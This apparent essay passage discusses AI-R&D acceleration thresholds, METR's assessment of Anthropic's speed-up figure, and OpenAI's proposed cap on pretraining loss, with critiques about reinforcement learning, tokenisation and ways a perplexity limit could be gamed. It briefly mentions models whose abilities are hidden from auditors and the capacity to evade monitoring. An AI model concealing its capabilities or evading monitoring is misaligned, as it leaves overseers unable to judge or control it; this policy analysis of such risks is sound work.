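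METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined the company's earlier data and found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just under the required factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Even if the standard error of the 1.97 estimate were only 0.1, the estimate would be less than a third of a standard error below 2, far too close to settle the matter. Readers can't work out the actual uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*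 (2026).

Both companies also publish figures about their use of AI. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). This figure measures effort rather than progress, because agents can spend days on work that produces nothing useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

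None of these thresholds or figures uses the mutual information between a model's activations and its outputs. Anthropic plans to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, in its alignment assessments, but not to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### A proposed cap on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the closest proposal to an information threshold. It suggests setting a threshold on a model's loss after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

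For a fixed set of text, this proposal is closely related to Ando's gate, which also amounts to a threshold on the loss. Once the loss is low enough, Ando would let an agent modify itself, while Pachocki would have developers stop. But a low loss only sets a lower bound on how much the activations reveal about the next token, and Pachocki's proposal uses that bound as a cap.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could exploit a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never writes the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would pass any limit despite having lost almost nothing of value. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

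Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good results on tasks such as mathematics and programming. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response to the proposal, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. The table shows figures from the response, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI is an index of general capability.

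| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A cap on loss between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a riskier way to improve a model.

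Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900 nats. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, so only one of these equally good models would seem to have reached that range. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises this objection about Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this part of the problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared set of test text.

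Loss may still be useful for following one company's progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample is small and that at least one researcher suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz considers this unlikely.

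Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support a cap on loss despite its flaws, because it would slow development and companies could amend it later. They warn that companies would keep finding better training methods under the cap, so progress could be very fast if it were lifted. They also suggest that auditors read the training code and train each model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. This would raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but the auditors could still miss an ability that their training failed to bring out.
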